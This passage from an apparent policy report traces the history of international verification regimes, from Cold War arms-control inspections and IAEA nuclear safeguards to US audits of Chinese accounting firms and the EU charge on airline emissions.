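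In a letter to Eisenhower that September, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, also objected that the plan would not reduce anyone's arms and that it left out American forces stationed in allied countries. The second objection was fair, because the plan was supposed to be reciprocal and many of the bombers that threatened the Soviet Union flew from bases in those countries.

Soviet proposals from the same period suggest that Moscow objected less to foreign observers than to what they would see. In May 1955 it proposed international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, to warn of preparations for a surprise attack. In November 1956 it said it would consider aerial photography in a strip of Europe extending 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances. That strip covered Germany and most of Poland but very little of the Soviet Union.

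The American offer was not wholly sincere either. Eisenhower had already approved a high-altitude spy plane, the U-2, which began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. He later said that he had expected Moscow to reject the offer. The flights, and the satellites that followed, gave the United States many of the photographs the offer would have provided, without Soviet consent. In 1992 members of NATO and of the former Soviet bloc signed a Treaty on Open Skies with safeguards that the 1955 offer had lacked. The parties agreed on the cameras, limited their resolution and made the pictures available to all of the treaty's members.

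### Inspections "anytime, anywhere"

In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva with an American draft of a treaty banning chemical weapons. The Soviet Union belonged to the conference and could propose amendments, but it had no part in writing the draft. Under the draft, a party that suspected another of cheating could demand to inspect a site at 24 hours' notice, and the host would have no right to refuse. People soon called this "anytime, anywhere" inspection.

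The phrase overstated the draft's reach. The strictest procedure applied only to sites that a government owned or controlled. At other sites, a weaker procedure let the host decline an inspection. Soviet negotiators pointed out that their state owned all Soviet chemical plants. Foreign inspectors could therefore demand entry to any of them, but could not do so at many private American factories capable of making the same chemicals. As with Open Skies, the two countries would have had unequal obligations under the same terms.

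The United States amended the draft in 1986 to apply the stricter procedure to private companies too. That met the Soviet complaint, but the Soviet Union did not accept until August 1987, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that his government now favoured compulsory inspections with no right of refusal. That October the Soviet army showed foreign delegates its chemical munitions at Shikhany, a testing ground on the Volga.

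American officials now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might ask to see. The intelligence agencies and the armed forces had secret sites unrelated to chemical weapons, including nuclear laboratories and factories building stealth aircraft. Chemical companies worried about protecting their formulas. Lawyers pointed out that the US Constitution restricts warrantless searches of private property. These problems had existed in 1984 but mattered less while Moscow was refusing inspections. Critics had suspected from the beginning that some Pentagon officials supported the clause because they expected Moscow to reject it.

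In July 1991 the United States, joined by Australia, Britain and Japan, proposed letting the host limit inspectors' access. Britain had been running practice inspections at its own military sites, including very secret ones, to find out how much it could show without exposing anything important. These exercises helped shape the rules for managed access in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in January 1993. Under those rules, a state may not refuse a challenge inspection, but it may negotiate how much access inspectors get. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way. Up to 108 hours can pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, which gives the host time to protect secrets and, critics say, to remove evidence.

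The United States later went further in its own law. A 1998 act lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exemption. The act also forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis.

The United States accepted a weaker version of the checks it had designed. This does not prove that the original offer was a bluff, since officials who write a rule with an adversary in mind can fail to think about how it would apply at home, and some may have meant the offer while others did not. The American reaction made the earlier Soviet fear of espionage look more reasonable, because American officials had the same fear once inspections became likely. Soviet acceptance did not prove good faith, since Soviet laboratories were secretly developing the nerve agents now known as Novichok while Shevardnadze was offering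 unrestricted access.

### The agreements of 1986 to 1988

The Soviet Union first accepted compulsory inspections on its own territory in August 1986, at a conference in Stockholm on military activities in Europe. It had resisted them since negotiations among the thirty-five participating states began there in January 1984. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would agree to them.

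Under the document that the conference adopted in September, a state that doubted whether another state had properly announced a military exercise could demand an inspection. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. They could stay for 48 hours and inspect from the ground, the air or both. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and every state could close certain sensitive places to inspectors. American officers carried out the first inspection in the Soviet Union in August 1987, at an exercise near Minsk.

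Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed that December, the two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, checked the lists by visiting each other's missile bases, and watched each other destroy the weapons, 2,692 in all. For up to thirteen years, American inspectors could live at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and watch the exits of a plant that had assembled one of the banned missiles and still made a similar one. Soviet inspectors had the same right outside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, in Utah. Five West European countries that had American missiles, or were due to receive them, also agreed to let Soviet inspectors in.

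Here, too, the United States reduced its demands as the Soviet Union became more willing to accept them. Early in 1987, the United States wanted the right to inspect suspected missile sites almost anywhere. Washington dropped the idea in August, after Moscow had shown that it might agree and would expect the same access in return. The official reason was that the two sides had by then settled on a total ban, which is easier to verify than a limit. Another reason was reluctance to open American and allied sites to Soviet inspectors.

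The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a dispute over how to measure underground nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited tests above 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected Soviet violations. The Reagan administration wanted to measure large tests on site by lowering a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred to use seismic waves, which instruments can record far away. The cable avoided the uncertainties of distant seismic readings, although analysts still needed data on the rock around the bomb. However, foreign technicians would have to work within metres of the host country's nuclear device and might learn something about its design.

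The two governments agreed to try both methods on each other's territory. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each host also made its own measurements, so the two teams could compare results from the same explosion. Before the tests, engineers had to agree on the equipment, the position of the holes and ways to stop the instruments from recording anything not needed to calculate the yield.

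### Leadership, reciprocity and technical work

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and the Stockholm talks are the best evidence of how much this mattered. The Soviet Union had helped write the Stockholm text from the start, the obligations applied to all parties, and no joint experiment preceded the agreement. The Soviet answer changed between 1984 and 1986 even though these conditions changed little. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and he saw less value than his predecessors had in using secrecy to keep Western governments uncertain. He could also overrule or persuade the officers who objected.

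The Soviet Union had moved toward accepting inspections before Gorbachev took office in 1985. In test-ban talks in the late 1970s, it accepted that one party could request an on-site inspection, although the other could decline. In February 1984, it agreed in principle to the continuous presence of inspectors where states destroyed their chemical weapons, at sites the host had declared. Under Gorbachev, it went further and accepted inspections at another government's demand.

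Reciprocity on its own had achieved little in 1955. Its clearest effect by the 1980s was that American officials moderated their demands when they expected Soviet inspectors to arrive under the same rules. That probably made the final terms easier for the Soviet military to accept. Reciprocity may also have helped Gorbachev at home, since he could point to Soviet officers inspecting bases in West Germany and Britain. In the chemical weapons talks, an amendment giving private firms equal treatment removed a real grievance, but Soviet acceptance came sixteen months later, so the amendment was at most one of the causes.

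Joint technical work mostly followed the political decision, with one unofficial exception. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismologists and their instruments near the Semipalatinsk test site, and they began recording that July. Gorbachev's government had to approve the arrangement, so it was partly another result of his leadership, but it also gave Soviet officials some experience of foreign scientists near a secret site before the Stockholm agreement.

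Despite goodwill, the two sides had not agreed on how to verify limits on nuclear tests. The 1988 experiment gave negotiators procedures that both sides had used. New rules in June 1990 allowed verification by cables, seismic instruments and on-site inspection, depending on the expected size of the explosion. The US Senate approved the 1974 treaty that September, and it entered into force in December, more than sixteen years after it was signed.

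## Nuclear safeguards: West Germany, India, Brazil and Argentina

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which provides for inspections in states without nuclear weapons. At the time, the Soviet Union was still refusing American inspections on its own territory. The inspectors come from the IAEA, the model for several proposed AI agencies. West Germany negotiated over the terms, India did not join, and Brazil and Argentina eventually set up their own inspectorate.

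### How the superpowers wrote the safeguards article

George Bunn, an American negotiator who took part in the drafting at a disarmament conference in Geneva, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that by 1967 the American and Soviet delegations could agree on most of the treaty, but not on how to verify a promise not to make nuclear weapons. Both governments had helped create the IAEA. Six West European countries also had Euratom, the Common Market's nuclear agency, which employed its own inspectors. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors in their plants, since some might be Soviet citizens. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspection of every Euratom member except France, which already had the bomb, but refused inspection of even its own civil plants.

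The American draft of August 1965 only asked states to cooperate in applying IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards, and a 1966 draft left out inspection. An official in Washington suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside auditors who check the books from time to time, but West Germany and Italy were unconvinced.

Bunn and a colleague then held informal talks with two Soviet diplomats. One of them, Roland Timerbaev, proposed that states could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". This would let Euratom negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty. The four men drafted a treaty article that neither government had authorised, and each side told its own government that the other had written it. The experiments on reactive devaluation suggest that this should have made the text less welcome in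 both capitals, but it hid that the negotiators had gone beyond their instructions. The head of the American delegation privately told the secretary of state what had happened. After changes requested by NATO members, the two delegations presented the article to the conference in January 1968.

West Germany had no seat at the Geneva conference, and secret progress between Washington and Moscow in late 1966 surprised its new government, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. But the United States consulted West Germany, and an American briefing paper of April 1967, in the Wilson Center's *The President's Trip to Germany* (1967), detailed West German suggestions that Washington had put into the draft. India and Brazil had seats at the conference and could propose amendments, but they could not veto what the superpowers agreed. West Germany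 joined the NPT before either of them, although it was the least represented of the three.

Article III of the treaty, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, under an agreement with the IAEA, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) have no such obligation. They promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and provides for no inspections of their progress.

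Safeguards are mainly a form of bookkeeping. A plant's operator records its nuclear material and the state reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to watch it between visits. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, because nobody can precisely measure everything in a plant's pipes and tanks. According to an Australian cable to the Department of External Affairs, a West German official then put the uncertainty at 1% to 2%. At a plant handling 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 1% is 10 kilograms, and the IAEA estimates that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

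### West Germany and the other industrial states

West German industry expected to compete for reactor and fuel sales with American and British companies that would not face international inspections. In early 1967 the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, raised industrial espionage with American officials in Washington, according to a chronology from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. British diplomats found the same worry in all the Euratom capitals. Papers at the Wilson Center describe fears there that the IAEA would absorb Euratom's powers and that inspectors from the nuclear powers would spy for their own industries. The industrial states also complained about the cost of inspections and the risk to confidential contracts, according to *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, which von Baeckmann wrote in 1988 while working for the agency.

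President Lyndon Johnson responded on 2 December 1967 that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards "that we are unwilling to accept ourselves", and offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The offers reduced the commercial disadvantage, but because they were voluntary, they left the legal inequality in place.

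The IAEA used the offers sparingly. In early discussions, the agency was expected to spend a fifth to a third of the effort that full inspection would take, concentrated on advanced plants and those most exposed to international competition. It never reached that level. Von Baeckmann reports about 900 man-days of inspection in the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union in 1986, against about 7,400 in states without nuclear weapons. In the United States, inspectors went to one fuel factory and two power reactors. A nuclear-weapon state could also withdraw material from safeguards by giving notice.

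Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) gives cost as the main reason, since inspecting a country that openly has nuclear weapons reveals little about proliferation. An American laboratory estimated in 1996 that covering all the nuclear material in the five recognised powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, compared with the 8,200 the IAEA was then using in total. Some governments were still asking for wider inspections in 2013, on grounds of fairness. Von Baeckmann nevertheless believes that the offers helped persuade other states to accept safeguards, and cites West Germany's declaration when it signed the treaty. West Germany ratified in 1975, more than five years before the American agreement with the IAEA took effect, so it could only have been responding to the promise.

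The industrial states had more influence over the detailed rules. In 1970 the IAEA set up a committee, open to all its members, to write a standard safeguards agreement. Nearly 50 took part, according to the IAEA (1971). States that had been outside the treaty negotiations could now help write the rules for inspections.

The most important result was a limit on routine inspections. Researchers at Karlsruhe, in West Germany, had argued that a few measurements at well-chosen places could track the flow of material through a plant, so inspectors would not need to move freely around it. The IAEA's published standard agreement adopts this principle and refers to instruments and other techniques "at certain strategic points". The official history of the IAEA, quoted in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), credits the Euratom delegations with confining inspectors on routine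 visits to points agreed in advance. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but rarely did.

The drawback of this concession later became clear in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly working on nuclear weapons, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting regularly. The agency had checked the material Iraq declared but had not looked in the other buildings. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a state gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

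When West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, it declared that safeguards must not affect the rights and obligations of Euratom and its members, and that it would delay ratification while Euratom negotiated with the IAEA. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) reproduces the declaration. Bunn attributes the Euratom states' bargaining power to this delay, since they could refuse to ratify if the terms were bad. Under the agreement they signed in 1973, Euratom carries out its own inspections and the IAEA verifies its findings, partly by observing Euratom's inspectors. This is close to the arrangement of bookkeepers and auditors that West Germany and Italy had earlier resisted, but they had now negotiated the details.

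West Germany objected to who had written the treaty, to its unequal terms and to its intrusive inspections, and it received concessions on all three. It did not sign under Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, despite Johnson's offer and the final treaty text. It signed in November 1969, the month after Brandt replaced him, so the change of government probably mattered most at that stage. West Germany did not ratify the treaty until the inspection terms were settled.

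West Germany's complaint about espionage may have hidden a wish to keep the option of building a bomb. Bunn says that West Germany and Italy had doubts about giving up that right for ever, and American intelligence estimated in 1966 that West Germany could produce enough material for a weapon within two years, according to a document cited by the National Security Archive. But according to the Australian cable, West German industry still worried about espionage in fuel manufacturing after one of the country's ambassadors had called the issue dead, and some American fuel companies shared the concern. West Germany also stopped objecting once it had limits on access and a role for Euratom, as one would expect if the complaint was sincere.

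### India

India wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations of their own, starting with an end to the production of material for weapons. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for a treaty with "an acceptable balance" of responsibilities between nuclear and non-nuclear states. India said the final text lacked this balance and refused to sign. Security was another reason, since China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. Declassified American papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describe India as having "China at her back".

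India refused the treaty but accepted IAEA safeguards on reactors it bought from the United States and Canada. These safeguards came under an older type of agreement, which the IAEA explains applies to specified plants and materials rather than a whole country. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from another reactor, which Canada had supplied without IAEA safeguards. The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 1992 made full safeguards a condition of major sales to any state other than the five recognised nuclear powers. After its 1998 weapon tests, India had an openly declared arsenal and a shortage of uranium for its power stations.

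In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan to resume civil nuclear trade. India would separate its civil plants from its military ones and open the civil plants to the IAEA. India chose which plants went on each list, after hard bargaining with Washington. It put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, on the civil list, including six already under safeguards. It kept the other eight outside safeguards, along with its experimental fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement in August 2008, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the group's rule the next month.

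India could now import uranium and reactors without giving up its weapons or joining the treaty. Its power stations had been running at about half their capacity for lack of fuel, and it soon bought uranium from France, Russia and Kazakhstan. Unlike the recognised nuclear powers, which can withdraw plants from safeguards, India had promised to keep its civil plants under them permanently. In return, the preamble to its agreement mentions unspecified "corrective measures" that India may take if foreign fuel supplies stop. Critics feared that India could use this phrase to justify ending inspections.

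Critics mainly objected that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. They also thought the exemption rewarded a country for staying out of the treaty. Pakistan asked why it should not receive the same treatment. Supporters replied that inspectors would visit more Indian plants than before and that three decades of restrictions had not stopped the weapons programme. In India, the opposition attacked the deal for the opposite reason. The communist parties said it would tie Indian foreign policy to Washington and withdrew their support from the government, which narrowly survived a confidence vote in July 2008.

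India's later conduct suggests that it cared less about inequality in general than about its own place in the unequal system. It accepted the 2008 arrangement although the five powers had not disarmed and countries such as Brazil still had to submit all their plants to safeguards. Nobody ever offered the equal treaty India had asked for, so its sincerity in 1968 remains untested. India objected to intrusive inspections mainly at military sites, which it kept closed. Lack of a role in writing the rules is the weakest explanation for India's refusal, since India had more access to the original negotiations than West Germany did. Still, drawing up its own list of plants must have made the later agreement easier to accept.

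### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil called the Non-Proliferation Treaty an affront to its sovereignty, and Argentina also refused to sign. Both wanted to enrich uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and both had military governments for much of the period. They objected to more than who wrote the treaty. Both had helped negotiate the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and requires IAEA safeguards, but neither let it take full effect on its territory until 1994.

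Brazil and Argentina opened their nuclear plants to each other first. In 1980 their military governments reached a nuclear cooperation agreement, which led to informal meetings of technical experts, according to Physics Today's *abacc to the future*. After elections brought civilian presidents to power, the two countries issued a joint declaration in 1985 on the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The presidents also visited each other's enrichment plants, which had been secret until a few years before. In 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the armed forces had dug for a nuclear test. That November, he and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, agreed on a common system of nuclear accounting.

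In July 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run this system. In December they and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994. Marzo (2021) describes it as a comprehensive safeguards agreement, meant to show other countries that both programmes were peaceful. The two states had therefore accepted the same safeguards coverage as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before either joined the treaty.

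Plant operators report their stocks and movements of nuclear material to the national authority, which passes the figures to ABACC. ABACC sends them on to the IAEA, and the two agencies then plan joint inspections. Under ABACC's procedure, inspectors first go to ABACC for a briefing on the plant and collect their instruments and metal seals. They then visit the plant, always accompanied by its operator, and afterwards write a report and return the equipment. Each country's inspectors inspect the other country's plants, with IAEA inspectors working beside them. The agencies can share equipment and avoid repeating each other's measurements, but the IAEA draws its own conclusions. In 2025 the system covered 75 plants and other facilities, and ABACC carried out 119 inspections.

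Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Joining added few new inspections, because the four-party agreement already covered all their nuclear material, and staying out had growing disadvantages. The suppliers' rule of 1992 required full safeguards, and both governments wanted foreign technology and better relations with Washington. Costa describes the two countries as pursuing credibility and commercial integration in the 1990s. Brazil gave more diplomatic reasons in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), its report to a conference of treaty members. It cited the easing of tensions after the Cold War and the stronger review process that members had adopted in 1995.

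Through ABACC, Brazil and Argentina had equal rights to inspect each other, although the treaty was still as unequal as in 1968. This supports the view that they had objected partly to who controlled the inspections, but it is not conclusive. By 1991 both had civilian leaders who saw little use for a bomb and might have accepted ordinary IAEA inspections without ABACC. CEBRI, a Brazilian policy institute, attributes ABACC's survival to equal inspections, continuity among its technical staff, distance from the foreign ministries, and a shared interest in avoiding an arms race.

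### Brazil's centrifuges and the Additional Protocol

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende. The Brazilian navy had developed the plant's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. Brazil hid them from inspectors behind panels and said it was protecting commercial secrets. The panels also blocked the view of inspectors from ABACC, the agency Brazil had founded with Argentina, so distrust of rules designed by foreigners cannot have been the whole reason.

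Inspectors can check an enrichment plant without learning how its centrifuges work, by measuring the uranium that goes in and comes out. But they must be confident that nobody can add or remove gas at a hidden point, so they need to see the pipes. Some American specialists suspected that Brazil was concealing its centrifuges to hide the foreign origin of their design, and others worried that Iran would demand the same restrictions on inspectors. After a visit in October, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections while the centrifuges stayed covered. Brazil's acceptance of this arrangement, a form of managed access, is consistent with a real concern about secrecy, though it doesn't show what Brazil wanted to keep secret.

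Brazil has resisted the Additional Protocol for longer. The standard agreement lets the IAEA verify the material a state has declared. The protocol helps it judge whether the state also has undeclared material, and inspectors may visit places with no uranium, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further obligations of this kind until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) reported that many South American countries gave the same reason for hesitating. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology, but accepted a regional inspection system such as ABACC as a substitute for the time being. This exception, examined in *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012), removed one of the main commercial reasons for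 Brazil and Argentina to sign.

Brazil had still not accepted the protocol in 2026. At the treaty's review conference on 5 May, Brazil (2026) called Additional Protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and said nobody could make them a condition for exercising treaty rights. It argued that joint inspections by ABACC and the IAEA already gave credible assurance, and that non-proliferation could not advance separately from disarmament. In August, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva visited the navy's nuclear centre at Aramar, where he defended uranium enrichment and a planned nuclear-powered submarine as matters of sovereignty, according to RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos*.

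Who wrote the model protocol explains little of Brazil's refusal, because the committee that negotiated it was open to all IAEA members. Brazil says it objects to inequality, and the nuclear powers' slow disarmament gives it a real grievance. But the protocol would also bring inspectors closer to centrifuge workshops and the submarine programme, where Brazil has secrets to protect. Since 2022 Brazil has been consulting the IAEA and ABACC on special procedures for the submarine's fuel, which are supposed to let the IAEA confirm, without learning how the submarine works, that none of the fuel goes into weapons. These talks may show how far Brazil is willing to negotiate over intrusive inspections.

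## Two regimes enforced through market access: Chinese audits and airline emissions

The United States and the European Union have each made access to their markets depend on checks that foreigners had no part in designing. American law lets a US board inspect the auditors of every company whose shares trade in New York. From 2012 the EU required every airline using its airports to account for its carbon emissions. Both had what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, because each could start without anyone else's consent. China resisted both regimes. It accepted the American inspectors in 2022, but the EU exempted long-haul flights before the first payment was due.

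### The audit law and China's refusal

In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board and open its work to inspection. Inspectors choose a few of the firm's audits, question the staff and read the working papers, which record what the auditors checked. American firms undergo the same inspections, so China could not complain of unequal obligations, but it had no part in writing the law.

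China kept the inspectors out. *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (Lee, 2022) describes 2009 rules from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the stock-market regulator, under which a foreign authority needed Chinese approval to inspect on the mainland and Chinese officials had to lead the inspection or supply the results. Beijing also said that companies' books contained state secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's securities regulator signals willingness to work with US over audit inspections*. This was plausible for some companies, because the working papers of a large state enterprise in a strategic industry might indirectly reveal national plans (Lee, 2022).

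The two sides tried to compromise. A 2013 memorandum let them exchange information for enforcement cases but left inspections unresolved. In 2016 they agreed on a trial inspection of one mainland firm, but the board could not finish it because Chinese authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others. China considered that it had cooperated. By April 2020 it had handed over papers on 14 companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S*.

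China's refusal did it little harm in these years, because its companies kept raising money in New York. The board could have deregistered the Chinese audit firms, but that would have left American investors holding shares in companies without a valid audit.

### The threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that its staff had invented about $300 million of sales. The Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act the following month, and it became law in December. The Act required the board to decide each year whether a foreign government was preventing it from inspecting auditors "completely". After three such findings in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, would have to ban trading in the shares of companies that still used the uninspected auditors. The penalty therefore fell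 on Chinese companies and their shareholders, and the SEC could not waive it as a diplomatic favour.

The board made its first finding against China in December 2021. The finding covered 15 audit firms, whose clients included more than 160 public companies worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. Trading bans could have begun in 2024, and the Senate had already passed a bill to shorten the period before a ban from three years to two.

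In April 2022 the CSRC published a draft revision of its confidentiality rules. The draft dropped a requirement that Chinese authorities carry out most of the on-site inspection and a ban on using ordinary computer systems to store working papers that contained state secrets. In August a CSRC official said that working papers generally do not contain state secrets, although Chinese authorities had cited such secrets when they withheld papers in 2016.

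The new rules made listed companies responsible for what they told their auditors. Hogan Lovells observed that some sensitive data might therefore never reach the audit firm, where an inspector could find it. China had found a way to protect its secrets without keeping inspectors out. This suggests that it did care about secrecy, but also that it could have solved the problem years earlier if it had wanted to. The final rules took effect in March 2023.

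### The protocol of August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. Neither side published the text, and their summaries differ. The PCAOB's same-day *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three terms. The board alone would choose the firms and audits it inspected, its staff would see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and they could interview anyone involved in an audit. The SEC added that nobody could withhold or black out anything, though inspectors might have to view some restricted data, such as personal details, without taking a copy at first.

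In the Chinese account, given in CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), American inspectors would get documents through the Chinese regulator and question audit staff with Chinese officials taking part. The two accounts are compatible if Chinese officials pass on every document and do not interfere in interviews. China Daily's *China, US regulators make big step in resolving audit dispute* (2022) presented access through the regulator as a way to protect information security.

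Beijing also described the agreement as reciprocal. According to China Justice Observer's *China and US Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement*, the CSRC said that the terms bound both sides equally and that each could inspect audit firms in the other's territory. This right has little practical value because American companies rarely list in mainland China, but it let the Chinese government present a demand from Congress as an agreement between equals.

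### The first inspections

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks from September to November 2022. The PCAOB says the inspection team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual. It examined eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four by PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The board's December *FACT SHEET* (2022) explains that it deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state enterprises. Neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities influenced the choice. China handed over everything the inspectors requested, and on 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction.

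The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. The PCAOB believed the auditors in these cases had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. It said such results were typical of first inspections in other countries. The findings at least show that the inspectors saw enough to criticise the firms' work. In November 2023 the board fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

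Congress kept up the pressure after China had cooperated. In late December 2022 it shortened the period before a trading ban to two years.

Some companies left the market instead. Two weeks before the protocol, five state companies announced that they would delist from the New York Stock Exchange: the oil companies Sinopec and PetroChina, a Sinopec subsidiary, the insurer China Life and the aluminium producer Chalco. They cited the cost of the listing and the small share of their trading that took place in New York. Lee thinks the announcement probably signalled that the government put national security before the benefits of an American listing. Two state airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, followed in January 2023. China protected particular companies and opened the rest, which is roughly what one would expect from a government worried about secrets.

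The arrangement still held in October 2026, though American officials had begun to question it. In February the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The American side insisted that it had not lowered its standards (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

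### The European charge on airline emissions

The EU runs a carbon market in which power stations and factories must surrender one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A 2008 directive added airlines, including foreign ones, to this market from 1 January 2012. It counted emissions from the whole of any flight that began or ended at a European airport. An independent verifier checked each airline's figures before the airline reported them to one European government.

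The United Nations already had a forum for aviation emissions, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to work through ICAO to limit emissions from international flights, but ICAO had not agreed on any binding measure. In 2007 most of its members urged states not to include foreign airlines in a carbon market without the consent of those airlines' governments. European governments formally disagreed and went ahead.

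An airline calculated what it owed from two formulas:

permits owed = tonnes of fuel burned × 3.15

free permits = payload in tonnes × distance in kilometres × 0.6797 ÷ 1,000

Burning a tonne of jet fuel produces 3.15 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The second formula allocated the free permits, 85% of the total, according to each airline's traffic in 2010.

Suppose an airliner burns 80 tonnes of fuel flying from San Francisco to London, so the airline owes 252 permits. The aircraft carries 250 passengers, counted at a standard 100 kilograms each with their luggage, and 8 tonnes of freight. Its payload is therefore 33 tonnes, carried over a distance that the rules count as about 8,700 kilometres. An airline that flew the same route with the same load in 2010 receives 195 free permits for the flight and must buy the other 57. At €7 each, roughly the price in 2012, they cost about €400, or €1.60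 per passenger. An airline that started the route after 2010 gets no free permits for it and pays about €1,760. The free permits favoured established airlines over fast-growing ones, including those of China and India, although the EU planned to set aside 3% of permits for newcomers and fast growers from 2013.

The main legal complaint was that the scheme counted emissions outside European airspace. American airlines told the EU's Court of Justice that only 9% of the emissions on this route were in European airspace, with 29% over the United States, 37% over Canada and 25% over the high seas. In the example, the airline would owe permits for all 252 tonnes, although its aircraft emitted only about 23 of them in European airspace.

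The court ruled for the EU on 21 December 2011. It held that the directive did not regulate foreign airspace, because it applied only to flights by airlines that chose to use a European airport. The EU could set conditions for landing there, and the length of the flight was used only to calculate the charge. The court also held that the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation did not bind the EU, which is not a party to it, although all its member states are. The ruling settled the question in European law but could not satisfy governments that did not accept the court's authority.

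### Resistance and suspension

On 6 February 2012, China's aviation regulator barred Chinese airlines from joining the scheme, or raising fares because of it, without government permission. A Chinese industry association had estimated that the scheme would cost them about 800 million yuan (roughly €95 million) in the first year. On 22 February, China, India, Russia, Japan, Brazil, the United States and 17 other states signed a declaration in Moscow. It listed possible countermeasures, including banning airlines from complying, reopening agreements on air routes and imposing charges on European airlines. In March, India told its airlines not to hand over data.

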